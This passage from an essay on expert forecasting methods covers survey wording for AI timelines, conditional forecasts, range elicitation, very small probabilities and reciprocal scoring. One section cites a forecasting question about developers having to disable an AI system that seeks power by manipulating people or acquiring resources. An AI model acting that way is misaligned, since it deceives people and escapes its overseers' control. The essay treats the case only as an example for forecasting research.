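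People do not answer so consistently. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, has used both forms, and fixed years have tended to produce later dates. AI Impacts combines both sets of answers into its headline dates, which hides the difference. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) calls the result "a complicated aggregate forecast".

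One possible reason is that asking about a fixed probability shares some of the problems of asking "when". Asking for the year by which something is 90% likely assumes its probability will eventually reach 90%. A researcher who sees a 30% chance that it will never happen has no year to give, but may offer one anyway out of politeness. A fixed-year question avoids this assumption, although the years listed may suggest what range the organisers consider reasonable.

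Evidence on which form is more reliable comes from questions about quantities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online and gave them sets of six forecasting questions, such as the dollar's closing value in roubles on 31 May 2024. In the fixed-value form, people divided 100% probability among five ranges of rouble values. In the fixed-probability form, they gave the values that the dollar had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of closing at or below. Each participant answered the same two sets of questions in the first and last of five surveys, with the forms swapped the second time.

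People's forecasting accuracy was more consistent across surveys with fixed probabilities than with fixed values. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for fixed probabilities and 0.26 for fixed values. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for fixed probabilities, compared with 17% for fixed values. Simulations suggested this was because a poor forecaster who puts nearly all the probability on one range in the fixed-value form can get lucky and receive a perfect score when the outcome is a surprise.

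This makes fixed probabilities the better choice for finding talented forecasters from a short test. It does not show that fixed probabilities produce more accurate forecasts, because the study scored the two forms with different formulas and the result is about how consistently each formula ranks people. Fixed probabilities also confused some participants, who gave values that fell as the percentages rose. An interviewer can catch that error immediately, and can guard against other errors by asking for a few points in each form and showing the expert both sets on one graph.

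### All tasks and all occupations

Changing the description of an event can move its expected date much further than changing the form of the question. AI Impacts asks some questions about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about when every occupation will be fully automatable. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Researchers answered the next survey in December 2024 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the new dates as 2042 and 2098 (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

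| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks or earlier, but the researchers put it more than half a century later. The gap is shrinking but is still almost three times the 19 years by which the date for all tasks has moved since the 2016 survey.

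Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, and that differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Respondents may think of technical problems when asked about "every task", but of how hard it would be to replace nurses, judges and priests when asked about "every occupation". The date for all tasks poorly summarises what the surveyed researchers believe about automation unless the date for all occupations appears beside it. An organiser who can speak to the experts could ask the same person both questions, point out the conflict, and ask which answer they would change.

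### Conditional forecasts and the coherence check

The dates for all tasks are also conditional. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a war or pandemic that halted research would not count against their forecasts. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance of such machines by 2047 on that assumption, but also a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent them by then. The researcher's unconditional probability is 80% × 50%, or 40%.

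A forecast of this kind, a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens, is a conditional forecast. If A is the outcome of interest and B is the condition, P(A|B) means the probability of A given B. An expert who gives probabilities for B, for A given B, and for A given that B does not happen has also implied a probability for A:

P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)P(not B)

Organisers can compare the probability implied by an expert's conditional answers with the expert's direct estimate. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the example of an expert who starts with a hasty 10% for an outcome, thinks about a related event, and ends up with 13%. The 13% could come from a 25% chance of the related event, a 40% chance of the outcome if it happens, and a 4% chance if it doesn't: 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.13. Organisers can also check without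 arithmetic that the direct estimate lies between the two conditional ones, as it must. An expert who says 10% overall cannot also say 15% if the event happens and 12% if it doesn't.

When the direct and calculated estimates differ, the expert should see both and decide which answer to revise, rather than have the organiser simply replace the direct estimate. The expert may have overlooked something when making the direct estimate, or may have guessed at an unfamiliar conditional probability. Molly's method of ranking conditions leaves inconsistent answers unchanged, on the grounds that a condition that changes someone's mind about the outcome was informative.

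The branches also have to cover every possibility. In the panel's ninth wave, panelists made some forecasts both for a world where AI progress is slow and for one where it is rapid. Combining those two forecasts into an overall probability would require a third forecast for everything in between, and a probability for each of the three kinds of world.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check against events than unconditional ones because the condition may never be met. If AI progress is slow, nobody can score a forecast that assumed rapid progress. Experts also have little reason to work hard on a forecast if they think its condition is far-fetched. Organisers learn more about calibration by including some conditions that will probably be met within a year or two.

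### Choosing the condition

A good condition has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecast substantially if it did. The Brier score offers a way to weigh these two considerations together. Learning whether B has happened lowers the expected Brier score of a coherent forecast of A by:

P(B) × P(not B) × [P(A|B) − P(A|not B)]²

Suppose an outcome has a probability of 10%. A dramatic event with a 1% chance would raise this to 60%, and its absence would lower it to about 9.5%. An ordinary event with a 40% chance would raise it to 19%, and its absence would lower it to 4%. Learning whether the dramatic event happens reduces the expected score by 0.0025, compared with 0.0054 for the ordinary one. The organiser should therefore prefer to ask about the ordinary event, even though it could never change the forecast as much.

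McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed an interview method for finding such conditions. They first asked 21 specialists in AI and existential risk, along with three skilled generalist forecasters, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for earlier events that each person thought at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their answer. That probability could be conditional on a previous event, so the events formed branches. The researchers turned the replies into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, gave probabilities for these events and said how each result would change their estimate of the risk.

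McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten popular questions about AI from two forecasting platforms. They scored each question by how much its answer should shift a forecaster's estimate, allowing for how likely each answer was. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

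The most informative question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response, had only about 6% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The deaths question probably did well partly because it describes an event close to extinction. Molly advises against conditions that share criteria with the outcome, since an expert can't learn anything about an outcome's causes from a condition that already includes the outcome.

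All of these scores come from eight people's predictions, often made very quickly, about how they would change their minds, so the scores do not show that the questions will give useful warning. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check from 2030 whether forecasters revise their views as they expected to. The method is also labor-intensive, since one set of questions took more than 20 interviews. Language models might reduce that work. In a blind comparison at a small event in 2023, participants rated questions from a specially trained model as more informative on average than those written by people in the room.

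A single tree does not suit every expert. Molly describes someone who regards a government's handling of two crises as evidence of its general competence in both cases, so asking about the second adds little. Another person sees the crises as unrelated and needs to be asked about both. Asking each of them to put probabilities on the other's tree shows whether they disagree about the numbers or about which events matter.

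### Conditions and causes

A conditional probability describes what an expert would believe on learning that the condition held, not whether the condition would cause the outcome. One question McCaslin and colleagues used is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it seeks power by means such as manipulating people or acquiring resources. An expert who learned that this had happened might raise the probability of extinction, because it would be evidence that such systems are dangerous. But disabling the system could still make extinction less likely, and an official who mistook the conditional forecast for a causal one might conclude that developers should leave it running.

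Readers could make a similar mistake with the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by attributing the whole difference between them to faster progress. In the ninth wave, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The figure for rapid progress is 52% higher, but a world with rapid progress may also have more online commerce, looser regulation, or more investment in security, and the experts' figures include whatever differences of this kind they had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute cautiously says that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the added risk. The title of its report on the next wave, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, is closer to a causal claim.

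Organisers who want experts to estimate a causal effect should describe an intervention and say what else stays the same. They might ask how much lower cybercrime losses would be if a factory fire, unrelated to AI policy, halved the supply of advanced chips for two years. The fire would slow AI progress, but the experts would learn nothing new from it about regulation or the behaviour of AI companies.

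### Does breaking up a question improve accuracy?

Splitting a question can correct one error and introduce several others, depending partly on how the parts are combined. A forecast split into separate cases is a weighted average of the estimates for each case, so errors can cancel. If two cases are equally likely and an expert's estimate for each is typically off by 10 points, in unrelated directions, the average will typically be off by about 7. The probabilities of steps in a chain are multiplied, so errors in the same direction accumulate. An expert who gives 80% to each of five necessary steps that deserve 90% will arrive at 33% instead of 59%. The chain also covers only one route to the outcome, and the expert may forget to add the others.

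In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition with language models as the forecasters. They randomly sampled 500 questions from a larger set about events in late 2025, such as policy decisions and court cases. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions relevant to the answer, and a model researched and forecast them. A second model then used the smaller questions, research and forecasts to make the final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the smaller questions.

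The improvement is modest, and it appeared in 94.4% of random samples of the results, just short of the usual 95% standard. Bosse and colleagues also split the scores as Murphy did, and found that calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008 but resolution also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. Since statistical correction can also repair calibration, a simple adjustment based on past forecasts might have achieved much of the same gain with less effort.

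The experiment cannot isolate the effect of decomposition, because the version with smaller questions also drew on more research, some of it gathered two days later. It also doesn't show that human experts would benefit from decomposition. Experts get tired, and they tend to give some probability to every possibility listed, so a long list of unlikely disasters could raise their total.

Separating "whether" from "when" is useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because a year alone leaves out the chance that the event never happens. With longer trees of conditional questions, organisers should ask the expert for a direct estimate before showing any branches, and keep it alongside the estimate calculated from the tree. If they do the same for questions that will be settled within a few months, they can compare the Brier scores of the two estimates to find out whether the extra questions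 helped their experts.

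## Asking for ranges and for very small probabilities

Forecasts often concern a quantity, such as how long an eruption will last. Experts usually express their uncertainty about it as a range, which tends to be too narrow. Welsh and Begg (2018) report in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* that ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the truth typically contain it less than half the time. Warning people about this or urging them to give wider ranges helps little, so researchers have tried changing the question.

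### Three-point and four-step questions

In a three-point question, the organiser sets a confidence level, such as 80%, and the expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. The expert has to choose limits that match that level, and how well people do this depends on the level. Budescu and Du found in 2007 that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right, and their 50% ranges too wide.

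A four-step question leaves the confidence level to the expert. An interviewer could ask a volcanologist:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest number of days the eruption could last?
2. Realistically, what is the highest number of days?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true number will lie between your lowest and highest?

This relies on people being better at judging how likely a range is to contain the truth than at producing a range to fit a given percentage, although Welsh and Begg note that they remain somewhat overconfident.

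Suppose the volcanologist answers 20 days, 80 days, 35 days and 60%. A colleague may be 90% confident in a different range, so the organiser rescales both to a common level, often 80%. Each limit moves away from the best guess (or towards it, for the colleague) in proportion to the change in confidence:

new lowest = 35 − (35 − 20) × 80/60 = 15 days

new highest = 35 + (80 − 35) × 80/60 = 95 days

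This calculation assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range. That would be correct if the volcanologist thought all durations between 10 and 35 days were equally likely, all durations between 35 and 110 days were equally likely, and anything else was impossible. Most people instead consider values gradually less likely the further they are from their best estimate. If their beliefs follow a bell curve, a 60% range has to become 52% wider to reach 80%, but the formula makes it only 33% wider. The rescaled range has a 74% chance of containing the truth, so a perfectly calibrated expert will look 6 points overconfident. Rescaling downwards causes the opposite error, since a 95% range shrunk to "80%" will still contain the truth about 90% of the time.

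An organiser who only wants to check calibration can avoid rescaling by comparing the average stated confidence with the share of ranges that contained the true value. If a decision depends on the limits, the interviewer can ask how likely the eruption is to end before the lowest value and how likely it is to outlast the highest.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, found that experts' 80% ranges from the four-step question contained the truth 68.1% of the time. They describe this overconfidence of 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3) as substantially lower than in previous studies. The experts chose their own confidence levels, so the researchers had to rescale the ranges to 80%, and this rescaling may account for part of the remaining gap.

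### Limits before the best guess

Protocols that use the four-step question often ask for the limits before the best guess. Thinking about extreme values first should bring more evidence to mind and stop experts from starting at their best guess and moving too little in either direction.

Three later online experiments tested this with American and Canadian adults, who gave their best guess either before or after the limits and the confidence rating. The 18 questions were about percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head, or the share of survey respondents who had petted a cat in the last three days. The analysis covered 550 people and excluded more than half of those recruited, because they had failed eligibility or attention checks or given unusable answers, such as a best guess outside their own range.

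Giving the limits first made best guesses significantly more accurate in only one of nine comparisons. Across the pooled experiments, accuracy improved by 0.285 standard deviations, which is modest for a method that adds three questions. In an earlier experiment, asking for four logically related probabilities and adjusting them to obey the rules of probability improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations. The order of the questions had no significant effect on the width of people's ranges, their confidence in them, or how often the ranges contained the truth. When rescaled to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth between 62% and 67% of the time.

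Both groups answered all four questions, so the experiments don't show whether choosing one's own confidence level helps. The confidence scale also started at 50%, so anyone less sure than that had to overstate their confidence. An organiser who needs a range anyway loses nothing by asking for the limits first, but there is little reason to ask for them if the organiser needs only a best guess.

### Building a range from more-or-less choices

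Welsh and Begg, who work on decision-making in the oil industry, developed a way to elicit a range without asking the expert for its limits. A computer starts with a range wide enough to include every reasonable answer and draws two values from it at random. The expert picks the one they think is closer to the truth and gives a confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). An expert who is certain has ruled out every value closer to the rejected number, so the program cuts the range at the midpoint between the two. At any lower confidence, the range stays the same. After ten rounds, the final range contains every value the expert has not ruled out.

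For the eruption, the program might start with 0 to 400 days and offer 40 and 240. If the volcanologist is certain that 40 is closer, the range shrinks to between 0 and 140 days. The program then offers 30 and 110, and the volcanologist chooses 30 with 80% confidence. This leaves the range unchanged, but the program uses the choice to make an estimate 80% of the way from the rejected 110 to the chosen 30, which is 46 days. If the volcanologist next chooses 60 over 20 with 55% confidence, the estimate is 42 days. The program averages these estimates to get its best guess, leaving out choices made with certainty and pairs that fall outside the final range.

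The rule for the best guess is a convention, and its result can differ from what the expert expects. If a volcanologist expects an eruption to last 10 days and is 90% sure that its true length is closer to 30 days than to 110, the rule gives a best guess of 38 days. Averaging over several pairs should reduce such errors, but it cannot remove them all.

The method is meant to preserve uncertainty. People who widen a range from a best guess tend to stop at the plausible limit nearest to that guess, while people who narrow a very wide range tend to stop at the one farthest from it. Showing many random values should also prevent any single number from pulling the answer towards it. In the first experiment, the best guesses showed no detectable pull towards the first pair of values displayed.

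Welsh and Begg compared the method with direct questions in four experiments. The fourth experiment first appeared in their 2015 paper, *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation*.

| Participants and task | Ranges containing the truth, more-or-less method | Ranges containing the truth, other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 31 students estimating the number of circles on a screen | about 85% | under 30% (three methods) |
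| 36 people estimating the number of circles on a screen | 91% | 69% (ten estimates in a row); 89% (ten estimates with other displays in between) |
| 60 people answering factual questions | 72% | 37% and 39% |
| 158 oil-industry staff forecasting prices, share values and weather | about 93% | about 75% |

In the first experiment, much of the improvement came from wider ranges. The more-or-less ranges averaged 264 circles, compared with 72 to 84 for the direct methods. Every display held between 100 and 300 circles, so a person who answered "100 to 300" each time without looking would have been right every time, with a narrower range than the more-or-less average. The best guesses are better evidence that the more-or-less method draws on what people know. They correlated at 0.64 with the true number, while the correlations for the direct methods were all close to zero. People looking at a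 screen full of circles should do better than that, and Welsh and Begg acknowledge that the students either found direct estimation extremely hard or were not trying.

Repetition may explain much of the more-or-less method's advantage. In the second experiment, estimating the same display ten times, with other displays in between, was almost as accurate. The average error was 23.5% with repeated estimates and 22.4% with the more-or-less method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the more-or-less method was much faster, taking 3 minutes compared with 17.

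The starting range also matters. For ten of the 15 factual questions, the program started with a range from zero to either two or five times the correct answer. No organiser could set such a range without knowing the answer, and it made very large overestimates impossible. The answers to the other five questions were percentages, so everyone had the same natural limits of 0 and 100. On these questions, the more-or-less method had no clear advantage. People using it overestimated the chance that their range contained the truth by 20 points, compared with 18 and 25 points for the direct methods. Across all 15 questions, the median error of the best guesses was about 50% whichever method people used.

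The forecasting experiment is the most relevant to expert panels, because it used industry professionals and real forecasts for 7 and 28 days ahead. If every range is expected to contain the truth, overconfidence was about 7 points with the more-or-less method and 25 with direct questions. But for many prices, the program's starting range extended only 5% or 10% either side of the current value. For silver, this was so narrow that some American participants could not have captured the true price whatever they chose, and Welsh and Begg dropped the question from that group's results. They did not compare the widths of the final ranges, because the starting ranges differed. It would also be useful to know how often the untouched starting range contained the truth.

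Scoring ranges only by how often they contain the truth will always favour wide ones, but a scoring rule can penalise width too. For an 80% range with equal chances of missing on either side, one proper rule sets the penalty as the width of the range plus ten times the distance from the range to the truth if the truth falls outside it. An organiser could use this rule to test whether more-or-less choices produce better ranges or just wider ones.

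### Odds instead of percentages

Even a well-calibrated range gives little information about outcomes outside it. The volcanologist's range of 15 to 95 days leaves a 20% chance that the eruption will be shorter or longer, and a city at risk from ash would want to know how likely it is to last several years. To find out, an interviewer may have to ask for a probability far below 1%, and the answer can depend enormously on how the question is asked.

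The most striking evidence comes from a public survey attached to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of global catastrophes from experts and superforecasters. The survey asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers were:

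| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answers fell by a factor of almost a million. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about the cause. One blamed the format, arguing that people mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%, as in elections, and see odds used for remote chances such as winning a lottery. Another suspected the examples, and the median answers were indeed close to the odds of becoming president.

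The second reader proposed testing whether the examples or the format matters more. One group would see very unlikely events expressed as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning. The other would see fairly ordinary events expressed as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. The first group should give lower estimates of extinction than the second if the examples matter more, and higher estimates if the format does.

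An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This seems reasonable, but the survey tested only the public. As the first reader pointed out, even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would be very large. It would turn an estimate of 1% into 0.001%.

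The ratio between the two risk estimates changed far less than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. A ratio of medians only roughly shows how people compared the risks, but the pattern suggests that they had some idea of the risks' relative size and almost none of their absolute size. An official could make some use of such answers to divide a fixed budget between risks, but not to decide how large the budget should be.

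### Helping experts with remote chances

In the post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. An interviewer therefore risks inflating a small probability just by raising the subject.

Morris suggests asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. This resembles both the more-or-less method and the bag of coloured balls. Runs of heads in coin tosses give a finer scale than the bag and require no knowledge of accident statistics. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, of 13 about 1 in 8,000, of 17 about 1 in 130,000, and of 20 about 1 in a million. The interviewer can narrow the answer down by asking whether the event is more or less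 likely than each run. The examples may influence the answer, so it would be sensible to start half of the experts with the long runs and the other half with the short ones. If the two halves give very different answers, the organisers should report both.

Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, proposes asking first for the order of magnitude (such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then for a more exact figure. He also recommends telling experts what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics has attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and may want to reconsider.

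Experts can also check a probability by converting it to a waiting time. If the risk were the same every year, a 5% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 would mean about one such event every 1,500 years, and a 1 in 15 million chance would mean less than one every billion years. The risk from a new technology is unlikely to be constant, so these waiting times don't refute either forecast. But an expert who finds the waiting time absurd has learned that the original number did not express what they believe.

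An extreme event also needs an exact definition. The tournament's extinction questions referred to a fall in the world's population to about 5,000. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the post, calculates that this means the death of 99.99994% of humanity, and suspects that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%. He suggests asking about several levels of loss. An expert who gives almost the same probability to the death of 99% of people and to the death of nearly everyone can then explain why the few survivors would be so unlikely to last.

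Some experts give a probability of exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that several forecasters, most of them superforecasters, did this for extinction risks. The analysis assumes they meant "astronomically low" and leaves their answers out of its averages. A median can include zeros because it depends only on the order of the answers. It is even better to ask during the interview whether zero means less than 1 in a million or truly impossible.

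### Why scoring barely helps

Proper scoring rules reward honesty about small probabilities in principle, but the reward is tiny. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening and a forecaster reports 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the error adds (0.03 − 0.001)², or about 0.0008, to the expected loss. Under the logarithmic rule it adds:

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.001) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.999) ≈ 0.07

If the organisers paid $100 × (1 − the Brier score), understating the risk by a factor of 30 would cost the forecaster about 8 cents on average. For rarer events, even an error of a factor of a thousand costs almost nothing:

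| True probability | Reported probability | Added to the expected Brier loss | Added to the expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.0008 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The logarithmic rule penalizes understating a risk more than overstating it by the same factor, but almost all of the penalty for understating comes in the rare cases where the event happens. On a single question with a true probability of 3%, a forecaster who says 0.1% will beat one who says 3% 97% of the time, under both the logarithmic rule and the Brier score. After 20 such independent questions, there is still a 54% chance that no event has happened and the forecaster who says 0.1% is ahead. After 100 questions, the forecaster who says 3% has a 95% chance of leading under the logarithmic rule and about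 an 81% chance under the Brier score. A forecaster who cares about next year's ranking can therefore do well by giving every disaster a probability near zero.

Checking the forecasts against events runs into the same shortage of data. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest probability that an uneventful record leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper limit. For small p, it is about 3/n:

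| Independent cases without an event | 95% upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A volcano that has been quiet for 300 years may still have a 1% chance of erupting each year, if its behaviour has not changed and one year's result does not affect the next. A hundred quiet years are compatible with an annual estimate of 3% from one expert and 0.1% from another.

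Organisers can pool forecasts about different events to get a larger sample. If an expert gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the organisers can reject the possibility that such events have a 1% chance on average. The events must be unrelated because 300 possible bank failures, for example, may all depend on whether there is a financial crisis. Even with pooling, no realistic number of questions can confirm a forecast of 1 in a million.

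According to Morris, some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters cannot reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a catastrophe given the lower figure should be treated as if it had the higher one. A safeguard certain to prevent a $100 billion disaster would then be worth up to $1 million instead of $1,000. Pinsent objects that forecasters are much more likely to overstate such risks, since people rarely think about chances of one in a hundred million and may use 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely. If he is right, raising every tiny forecast would exaggerate these risks further.

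Morris proposes to study this by testing top forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers can establish the true probabilities. A computer can run each world millions of times, which solves the shortage of cases. The test could show whether a forecaster can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million when the evidence is available, though someone who passes may still know very little about the chance of a real catastrophe.

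## Rewarding forecasts whose outcome comes too late

Researchers can score forecasts about a simulated world as soon as the simulation ends, but they can't score a real forecast for 2100 until then. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 payable in 2100 is worth about $2.70 in 2026, and few of today's experts will be alive to collect it. If the Brier score determined how much of the $100 an expert received, exaggerating a probability by 10 percentage points would reduce the expected payment by only about 3 cents in today's money.

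Extinction adds another problem, since nobody collects on a correct forecast of it. Suppose an expert gives extinction a probability of p, reports q, and will receive $100 × (1 − the Brier score) in 2100. The money is worth $100 × (1 − q²) if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected value is:

(1 − p) × $100 × (1 − q²)

This is highest at q = 0, so the payment rewards everyone for reporting zero, whatever they believe.

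Several methods get round the wait by comparing an expert's answer with other people's answers, which are available immediately.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. The procedure has three steps:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
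2. Each person studies the question and predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organisers compare each prediction with the other team's actual median and pay a prize that shrinks with the square of the distance.

If one team's median for a catastrophe by 2100 is 4%, a member of the other team who said 5% is off by 1 point, while one who said 14% is off by 10 points and receives a penalty 100 times as large. Both learn their penalties within days.

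No forecaster's prize depends on the truth, so the method works only if something else brings predictions close to it. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* bases its argument on the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

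Forecasters could also match on answers that took less work, though. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If everyone says 0, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, and the same is true of 100 million and 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everyone believes that serious modelling leads to the same number, Bob and Charlie have to do it too in order to match her.

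### When honesty pays

A more general model, set out with the weights written correctly in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), assumes that a forecaster cares about two distances: from the truth, with weight α, and from the other forecasters' average, with weight π, which the organiser raises by offering a larger prize. The best forecast is then:

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

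In the model, each forecaster has one unbiased piece of evidence and no reason to think the others' evidence leans either way. Each therefore expects the average of the others' estimates to equal their own, and the formula returns that estimate. A larger prize makes people work harder without making them less honest.

The result depends on that assumption. Suppose a forecaster estimates 10%, expects the others to average 5%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best forecast is (10 + 4 × 5)/5, or 6%. When forecasters expect the others to be wrong, a larger prize moves their reports further from their beliefs.

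Karger and colleagues discuss this problem and three others. To address expected bias, they suggest recruiting people whose records give no reason to expect it. To discourage laziness, they suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having judges rate the written reasoning. To discourage collusion, they suggest keeping team membership anonymous or using more than two teams.

Private information remains a problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language scores better by ignoring it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. With a dozen people, the size of the teams in their policy tournament, it is 28%. The calculation also assumes that whoever finds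 the article can persuade the rest of the team that it matters.

### Testing the method on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions whose answers would be known by the end of the month, including oil prices, Covid-19 cases and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. Everyone gave a best estimate (the value the outcome had a 50% chance of exceeding) and four other percentiles. The errors below are group medians, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

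| Group | Who won the prizes | Error of the best estimate | Error over all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (433 people) | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes (423) | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring (428) | The five closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters (17) | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

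People trying to match the superforecasters gave best estimates as accurate as those of people trying to match reality, and both were more accurate than the control group's. Both groups also spent longer on the survey, with medians of 44 and 41 minutes, compared with 37 for the control group.

Over all five percentiles, reciprocal scoring did significantly worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03), but this comparison is hard to interpret. The error measure adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome. It rewards narrow ranges, because a forecaster minimises the expected error by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The typical range was narrower in the group scored on outcomes than in the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions, and equally wide on the other two. Some of the outcome-scored group's advantage may therefore come from narrower ranges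 rather than better knowledge.

A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which tied their forecasts to reality. The participants only had to predict those forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that this is closer to scoring people against a good proxy than to reciprocal scoring. On a question about 2100, both teams would be predicting each other's forecasts, and neither would be rewarded for predicting the outcome.

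### Two teams predicting each other

The second study did have two teams predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. Over two weeks, the teams forecast US deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, first with no change in policy and then assuming that the whole country immediately adopted a particular measure, such as a mask mandate. They considered 11 single measures and two packages of measures. Because the forecasts assumed immediate adoption, forecasters did not have to consider whether a mandate would be more likely in a worse epidemic.

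The teams ranked the measures similarly by how many deaths they would prevent in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year. Nobody can observe what would have happened under these policies. Later research on similar measures supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranks of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but the support for stay-at-home orders was weaker.

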